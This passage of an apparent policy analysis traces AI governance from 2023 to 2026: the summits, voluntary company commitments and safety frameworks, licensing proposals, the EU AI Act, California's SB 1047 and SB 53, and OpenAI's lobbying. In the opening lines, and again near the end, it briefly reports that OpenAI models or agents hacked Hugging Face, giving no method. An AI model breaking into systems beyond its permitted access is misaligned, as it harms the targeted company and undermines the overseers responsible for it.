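They left it to member states to decide when one of these had happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. That is at least close to the first item on the list, but member states have not opened formal talks.

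### The summits

Governments working outside the UN moved faster, mainly because they asked for less. In 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process within the G7, a group of rich democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers and later added a framework for companies to report on themselves. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts the next month (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

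Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had the broadest political support. All 28 governments present, including China's, signed a non-binding declaration promising closer cooperation on AI risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, governments also agreed to support a report led by Bengio on the state of the science, and several companies agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By April 2024, three of the four main developers had reportedly not given the institute that access.

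At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model gives too much help with biological or chemical weapons. The UK government said countries had never agreed to do this before. None of the lab leaders' 2023 proposals had included such a threshold. But the Paris summit in February 2025 did not produce the thresholds.

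China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did sign the one in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. So neither of the two summits after Bletchley produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed, and an international inspectorate would need both countries.

### Licensing in Washington

A week after Altman's hearing, the Senate seemed keen to act but had little to vote on. The law firm Pillsbury listed five legislative efforts for its clients, of which two concerned data privacy and one would have created a regulator for digital platforms. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was still drafting an AI bill.

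Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to Altman's request. In September 2023 they published a short framework for an AI law. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, and it could audit applicants. To keep a license, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, which had been Hawley's preference in May.

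The framework listed GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license. Altman had told the Senate that he wanted licensing only for future systems, so the framework was stricter than his proposal on the point that mattered most to OpenAI's business.

Licensing never lost a vote in the Senate, because it never got one. Several things probably worked against it, and it is hard to say which mattered most:

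- Microsoft wanted a licensing agency and Google did not, so senators could not present licensing as the industry's own wish.
- Nobody had a good threshold to write into a bill.
- The Biden administration was getting promises from the companies and preparing an executive order, which made a law look less urgent.
- In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and did not propose a licensing agency.
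- Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and opposed this kind of regulation.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 included one compulsory rule for frontier AI. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. This was a form of registration, the weaker option in Altman's written testimony. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

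His own order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Developers can refuse, and Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Yet by July 2026 the same administration had put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Tanner and colleagues, this left many of America's partners wanting reassurance that they would still have access to American models. A government can evidently hold back a model without a licensing law, but under the schemes proposed in 2023 the company would have known in advance which tests it had to pass.

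### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having internal and external testers attack the companies' models to find dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what the models could do.

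The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. OpenAI's founders had wanted the same exemption for less powerful models under licensing. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues.

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum has published guidance on what a safety framework should contain, but its members are the companies that would need supervising, and it has no power to punish them.

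The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including China's Zhipu.ai and an institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

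This is the closest the companies have come to accepting a limit on their next model. But each company sets its own threshold, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company could keep its promise and still release a risky model by setting the threshold high enough. Seventeen Chinese developers made broadly similar promises later that year, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

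### Did they keep their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. Membership probably raised their scores, since two of the indicators concern having a forum for sharing information.

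The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. If this reflects what they do, it is the most worrying result, because an inspectorate could not oversee a stolen model. But the study measures disclosure, and a company may have excellent security and sensibly say nothing about it. Several of the eleven also do not mainly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both points. Their main complaint is that the White House created no way to monitor the promises, so two years later nobody outside the companies could tell whether they had kept them.

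It is easier to check whether companies published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, and the record is mixed. Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The signatories without one included France's Mistral AI, all three Chinese companies, and Inflection, Suleyman's former company. IBM and Samsung had published something, but not a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty as breaking their promise.

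*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores were unsurprising, since these industries have had decades to develop their standards. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have done much better with methods some already used.

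Many of the companies' frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who decides. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk relative to competitors, so they could all become a little more careless together without breaking their own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

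Companies' safety frameworks now have some legal weight. The EU AI Act's code of practice and California's SB 53 both require large developers to have one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though a vague framework is hard to violate. OpenAI's founders had proposed this order, with companies adopting safety measures voluntarily before individual countries required them.

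### Testing without powers

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The institutes study dangerous abilities in AI models and, when companies allow it, test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American institute in 2024. The Trump administration renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

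The center belongs to NIST, the agency that Amodei had suggested as an overseer in 2023. Government specialists now do some of the testing he asked for, but they don't have the power to block a model that fails, which was the main point of his proposal. Trump's June order gives the Treasury and the security agencies the lead on early access and NIST only a consultative role. It isn't clear whether the center's testing will be linked to early access under the order.

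The table compares what governments and companies set up in 2023 and 2024 with the four functions of an international body.

| Arrangement | Assess evidence | Do research | Set standards | Inspect and enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Shares members' findings | Some | Suggests good practice | No |
| White House commitments | No | Companies promise some | Broad promises | No |
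| Hiroshima process | No | No | Voluntary code | Companies report on themselves |
| Bletchley summit and science report | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI safety institutes | Yes, for their governments | Yes | Guidance | Tests by consent; no enforcement |
| Seoul commitments | Companies assess themselves | No | Each company sets its own | No |

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

Member states adopted two of the advisory body's lighter proposals. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are its co-chairs. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July.

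Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicize the science. Suleyman and Amodei had also wanted the panel they proposed to stay out of policy.

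In other ways the UN panel differs somewhat from what the company leaders proposed. It covers health, jobs, culture and child safety as well as the abilities and risks of frontier models, and its mandate is for three years. Like the panel they proposed, it depends on the companies for much of its evidence. At a meeting of policy experts that Tanner and colleagues summarized in July, participants complained that they could see little of the companies' internal safety practices beyond what the companies published.

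The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN member states had a seat, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This suggests that governments may not demand an inspectorate, since many of them are more worried about missing out on AI than about being harmed by it.

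The Geneva dialogue is a meeting and performs none of the four functions. Its current mandate allows only one more, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Guterres, the most senior supporter of an AI agency, is stepping down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor will be critical.

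China has meanwhile started its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy. The organization mainly offers developing countries access to AI, which makes it closer to the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues described than to the IAEA. Some participants at the July meeting thought it was mostly for show.

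### Washington and Beijing talk

In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The same week his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. But officials from both countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

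After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. They could not agree on a name for the subject. The White House text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). More seriously, neither side has said which incidents the channel would cover or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

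The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump repeated that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

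None of this lets either side check anything. The incident channel resembles the warnings that Klyman and Piliero preferred to inspections, but they wanted notice before a large training run, whereas a call about an incident would come after something had gone wrong. Still, the channel involves the two governments whose consent matters most. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If the two agreed on real limits, an inspectorate with only them as members could cover most of that computing power.

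### Which requests did governments meet?

Governments were most willing to grant requests that did not require companies or states to change what they were doing. The only request they have more or less fully met is the one for a scientific panel, which took more than two years. At the G7 summit in June 2026, lab leaders asked for a US-led standards body.

| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
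|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Hassabis, Suleyman, Amodei | Largely met by the UN panel |
| Voluntary safety steps, then national laws | OpenAI's founders | Met in part; many frameworks are vague, and the EU and California have some binding rules |
| Government safety tests before release | Altman, Amodei | Met in part; American testing is voluntary |
| Protection of the chip supply chain | Amodei | Met in part; the US restricts chip exports, and Xi wants looser controls |
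| American license for frontier models | Altman, Marcus, Microsoft | Not met; Trump's 2026 order rules it out |
| "CERN for AI safety" | Hassabis, Marcus | Not met; national institutes do some of the research |
| Joint government project to build frontier AI | OpenAI's founders, as an option | Not met |
| Agreed limit on yearly growth in capability | OpenAI's founders, as an option | Not met |
| International authority with inspectors | OpenAI's founders; Hassabis "one day" | Not met; no formal talks |

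## Did the companies lobby for the rules they had asked for?

The companies lobbied only partly for the rules they had asked for, and OpenAI's lobbying was the least consistent with its requests. Before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI had pressed EU officials for lighter rules on the models it was already selling. In 2024 it opposed a California bill that contained several of the safeguards he had listed. By September 2026 it supported state laws with some of the same duties. Google and Meta also opposed the California bill, but neither had asked for licensing.

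### OpenAI in Brussels

The EU's draft AI Act put its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in education and employment. Companies would have to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022 European officials were considering whether general-purpose models, which people can use for almost any purpose, should count as high-risk too.

OpenAI argued that the EU's proposed AI Act should not treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on documents Time obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that three OpenAI employees raised this worry with European Commission officials in June 2022. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

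That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it accepted that customers could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses. It asked for several changes:

- Officials should drop an amendment that made generative AI high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labeling AI content were enough.
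- Minor uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting a job description, or exam questions for a person to check.
- Companies should be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment.

The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. This version omitted both the amendment and earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Lawmakers had also added an exemption that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", according to Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now. Instead of giving "foundation models" high-risk status, Parliament gave them a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Time that it had supported this new category.

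Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI did get what it asked for, but the documents don't prove that its lobbying was the reason. Microsoft and Google had argued for much the same thing. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments, that the draft had changed a great deal since, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

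The dates also make OpenAI's positions easier to reconcile. The white paper came two months before ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, in which he said he did not want licensing for the models of the day. A company can consistently believe that GPT-3 needs rules only for its riskier uses and that a far stronger model needs a license. OpenAI also had a principled reason to dislike slow official reviews. Altman said in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037* that releasing weak systems early gives people and institutions time to work out what regulation they need. His staff had made the same case to the Commission in March 2023, calling the approach "learning by operating".

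Leufer's complaint is harder to answer. OpenAI had described its safety measures at length, called them "industry-leading", and apparently cited them as a reason to keep its models out of the high-risk category. But when someone proposed making such measures "a regulatory floor", Leufer said, OpenAI said no. Wiener met much the same resistance in California.

### The threat to leave the EU

On 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI's founders called for an international authority, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported the remark the same day. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* quotes him more fully: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." Altman added that there were "technical limits to what's possible".

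Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). By Friday, Altman had tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

The threat was milder than the headlines suggested, since any company that can't obey a law has to leave or break it. But lawmakers were still writing this law, and such a warning puts pressure on them whether or not the speaker means it. In May Altman also told Reuters that the draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to the German broadcaster DW. By then the draft already contained the new rules for foundation models. Yet in June OpenAI told Time that it supported the foundation model category at the center of the draft. Perhaps OpenAI liked having a separate category but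 not the duties that came with it.

### Where the EU's rules ended up

The final Act gives general-purpose models their own rules. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

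A model falls into that group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides it has high-impact capabilities. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order. INNOQ's *General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Models* also lists stronger cybersecurity and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, among the duties.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Only the Commission can enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of annual turnover, but it could not fine companies until August 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU* (2024).

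The EU's rules are closer to Altman's Senate testimony than to the white paper. They put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, whatever people use them for, and require tests. Companies must register such a model by notifying the Commission, but they don't need a license.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. He changed it several times before the legislature passed it at the end of August.

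The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have been adjusted only for inflation.

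Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision; and other harm of comparable severity. It did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

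The developer then had to assess the model before releasing it, and could not release it if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. But no official had to approve the release. The developer would have sent the state attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after the release.

The attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, that is $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. Under SB 53, which California passed the following year, the maximum is $1 million.

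| Duty in SB 1047 | What Altman told Kennedy and Graham in 2023 | Had he asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Special rules above 10^26 operations and $100 million | License "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | Yes, though he preferred to measure capability directly |
| Compliance statement within 30 days after release | A license, which implies permission beforehand | He had asked for more |
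| Attorney general can sue and seek a court order | An agency can revoke the license | He had asked for more |
| Developer designs its own tests and may not release a model with unreasonable risk | A model has to pass specific tests before release | Mostly; he wanted common standards |
| Yearly outside audit from 2026 | Independent audits of whether a model meets the standards | Yes, in substance |
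| Ability to shut a model down | Not in his answer | No |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Not in his answer | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not in his answer | No |
| Cloud companies check customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | Not in his answer | No |

The bill was usually milder than Altman's answer where the two overlapped. Most of the bill's additions were meant to help find out what had gone wrong, and a licensing agency would probably have wanted them too.

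Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance team that year, supported the bill mainly for its whistleblower protections and transparency. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because OpenAI has not said how much computation its models of that period used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bill would have covered this one. The bill's whistleblower protections extended to smaller models too, but only if an employee had reason to think the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

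### What the companies said about the bill

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, supported the goal of safe frontier AI but wanted the federal government to write the rules. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear threats, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and cause engineers to leave California.

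Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, although Kwon had objected to having the attorney general and a new state board oversee the safety protocols. Kwon did not say that any of the tests or audits were unreasonable.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta wrote that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open models like its own Llama. These objections were consistent with the companies' earlier positions, since Google had preferred existing regulators in 2023 and Meta had never accepted that the danger was so large. Microsoft,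 by contrast, had asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, yet The Markup counted it among the bill's opponents a year later.

Anthropic moved from conditional opposition to cautious approval. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill if legislators changed it substantially. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan before any catastrophe had happened. Anthropic wanted the state to require companies to publish their plans and punish them for lying about them, but let them decide what the plans contained. Under its proposal, a company would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

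This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony a year earlier, when he told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Under Anthropic's version, California could have intervened early only if a company had no plan, ignored it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had a reasonable explanation. Its leaders had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models might have written the wrong tests into law. But Amodei already knew in 2023 that the science of testing was at an early stage, and he still asked for compulsory tests.

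Legislators accepted many of the amendments. They dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. They kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic (2024) was "not certain of this". He agreed with OpenAI that in theory the federal government might handle these risks best, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

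Musk backed the bill five days later, saying it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it (Fortune, 2024). He owned an AI company by then, so the rules could have applied to his own models.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. This objection is much closer to IBM's argument in 2023 than to Altman's.

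The dollar floor strengthens Newsom's first point. If costs fell at the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a model equal to one that cost $1 billion in 2024 would have cost $100 million in 2026. The bill would not have covered that model or any cheaper equivalent. But this was a reason to let the state lower the floor, whereas the veto left the billion-dollar models uncovered too.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected its main argument. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. He had many other people to listen to. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats list eight California members of Congress who wrote to him about it, and OpenAI's letter says members of the delegation had urged a veto. Nobody can say how much the companies' letters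 influenced his decision.

### Can a company oppose a bill and still want regulation?

A company can support regulation and still oppose a particular rule, for example because the wrong level of government is setting it. The companies and their allies raised three objections that were compatible with wanting regulation, though some were much stronger than others.

OpenAI objected that California was the wrong level of government to set the rules. Altman had asked Congress for a national agency and had never asked for state ones. A state attorney general has no access to classified intelligence about biological weapons, and fifty different state laws would be a nuisance. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, rarely contacted the state legislature but felt strongly enough to write to Wiener, according to House Science Committee Democrats (2024).

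If OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, it should have been pushing for a similar law in Washington. Kwon's letter named three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. As he described them, one would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would support AI education, but none would impose a duty on companies that build frontier models. Kwon did not mention Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, the federal proposal closest to what Altman had requested. The framework was only an outline, but OpenAI could have said it wanted something similar. In 2025 Altman rejected prior approval at the federal level too, which a preference for federal over state law can't explain.

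The complaint about the threshold came more from Newsom than from OpenAI. Altman had accepted computation as a starting point, and OpenAI didn't discuss the threshold in its letter. Anthropic thought the $100 million limit was sensible because it spared smaller companies.

The last objection was that the bill should have targeted the people who misuse models, not the developers. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, argued in a coalition letter that the liability would stop companies from releasing large models openly. This objection has some merit. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the developer still had to consider what others might do with a modified version, and a company can't do much about that after publishing a model's weights.

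Anthropic had the best reply to the objection that developers should not be responsible for how others misuse their models. A court would not blame a laptop maker because a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, it argued, since the maker could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so it has a duty to try. Altman's licensing plan had the same premise, because it put the burden on developers long before anyone misused a model. Meta could raise the objection without contradicting itself, but OpenAI would have had trouble doing so, and its letter did not include it.

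Senator Scott Wiener's strongest argument for SB 1047 was that the companies had already promised much of what it required. In his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had made such promises in Seoul three months earlier, and SB 1047 would have let California sue companies that broke them.

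### State and federal bills in 2025 and 2026

Senator Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53, which requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill followed the advice of a group of experts Newsom had convened. New York and Illinois later also passed laws on frontier AI.

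By July 2026 OpenAI had changed its mind about at least some state laws. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called the new approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). He wanted states to pass matching laws until they amounted to a national standard that Congress could adopt. He said the laws should all include a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

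SB 1047 had contained all of these. Lehane's list leaves out the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the provision closest to Altman's pass-or-fail tests. Lehane also repeated Kwon's warning that states should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews.

Eight weeks later OpenAI went further. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four California bills:

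- SB 813 sets up a way to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 regulates AI auditors.
- SB 1119 protects children who use companion chatbots, with age checks, audits and parental controls.
- AB 1864 makes companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards, to make biological attacks harder.

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He still preferred federal rules for independent assessments, but now thought California should go ahead without them, a concession on the point OpenAI had fought over in 2024.

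OpenAI also gave up little by endorsing the bills. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could not have helped them there. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). As Lehane describes the four bills, only SB 1119 puts duties directly on companies that offer chatbots, while the others regulate assessors, auditors and gene-synthesis firms.

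OpenAI's record on protecting children is also disputed. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote an earlier California law on chatbots, accused the company of using a ballot initiative to write that law's protections into the state constitution, where legislators would find them very hard to strengthen. His office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections* presents only his side. If he is right, OpenAI was asking for regulation partly to limit how strict it could become.

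Lehane says that OpenAI supported SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, but he does not say when. A company risks more by backing a bill in committee than by praising it after a governor signs it. By this standard, Anthropic did more for SB 1047 than OpenAI did for the four bills of 2026, because Anthropic sent its letters while legislators could still change the bill and the governor could still veto it. Anthropic's first letter also weakened the bill.

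In 2026 the lawmakers behind the three state laws, Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, also called on the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent checks. Their proposal is close to the yearly limit that OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, links the call to reports about the OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face. In September Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not mention the lawmakers' proposal.

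In the same post, Lehane asked Congress for mandatory national rules, based on capability, for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He wanted testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. This was the most OpenAI had asked of Congress since 2023, though it did not include a license. In a July post, he had praised the work of two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, on a federal framework. But in neither post did he endorse a particular federal bill that would bind OpenAI, although the company had implied it would support one when it argued against SB 1047.

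## How did each leader's position change after 2023?

In 2023 Altman asked for an American license and an international authority. By May 2025 he opposed the license, and he was still lobbying against it in June 2026. He revived the idea of an authority in February 2026, but the plan OpenAI published that November did not include one. Amodei went from asking for compulsory tests to asking for only compulsory disclosure, but in 2026 he asked for more than he had in 2023. In 2023 Hassabis thought an inspectorate might come "one day", and by July 2026 he was asking for a watchdog.

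### Altman turns against the license

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked in his opening statement whether the country would choose entrepreneurial freedom or the "command and control policies of Europe". Altman departed from his prepared remarks to say that Cruz had inspired him and that he didn't want to live in Europe either.

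He then rejected several specific proposals for regulation, according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). He said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. When asked about the milder idea of having NIST set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Later he supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Accounts differ slightly on what Altman called "disastrous." Tech Brew took him to mean a requirement for government approval, whereas Lima-Strong describes a requirement that developers do the vetting. Tech Brew's reading is more likely, because OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models for dangerous abilities. Rejecting government approval is still a reversal, because two years before the remark Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

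Brad Smith of Microsoft also changed his message. In May 2023 he called for a licensing agency. He later joined Altman on a panel of executives who urged senators to take a hands-off approach, and told them that the race with China would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely.

By June 2026 Altman's position had become more detailed. Days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Altman spent a week in Washington urging Congress not to require federal approval before a release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, which relied on people familiar with his message. He also wanted Congress to spend more on AI testing at the Commerce Department and to hire scientists who understood cyberattacks, biological weapons and national security. House Speaker Mike Johnson met him that week and afterwards spoke of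 a "light touch" framework.

Altman's 2026 plan was friendlier to government than his 2025 testimony. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so he now wanted to expand testing at a department whose standards he had thought unnecessary a year earlier. But he wanted testers who could not stop a release. If a new model were found to give useful help with making a pathogen, the agency in his 2023 plan would refuse the license, while the testers in his 2026 plan would tell the company and let it decide. In a clear case most companies would probably hold the model back. The plans differ more when the result is ambiguous, the company thinks its safeguards are good enough, and a competitor is about to release something similar.

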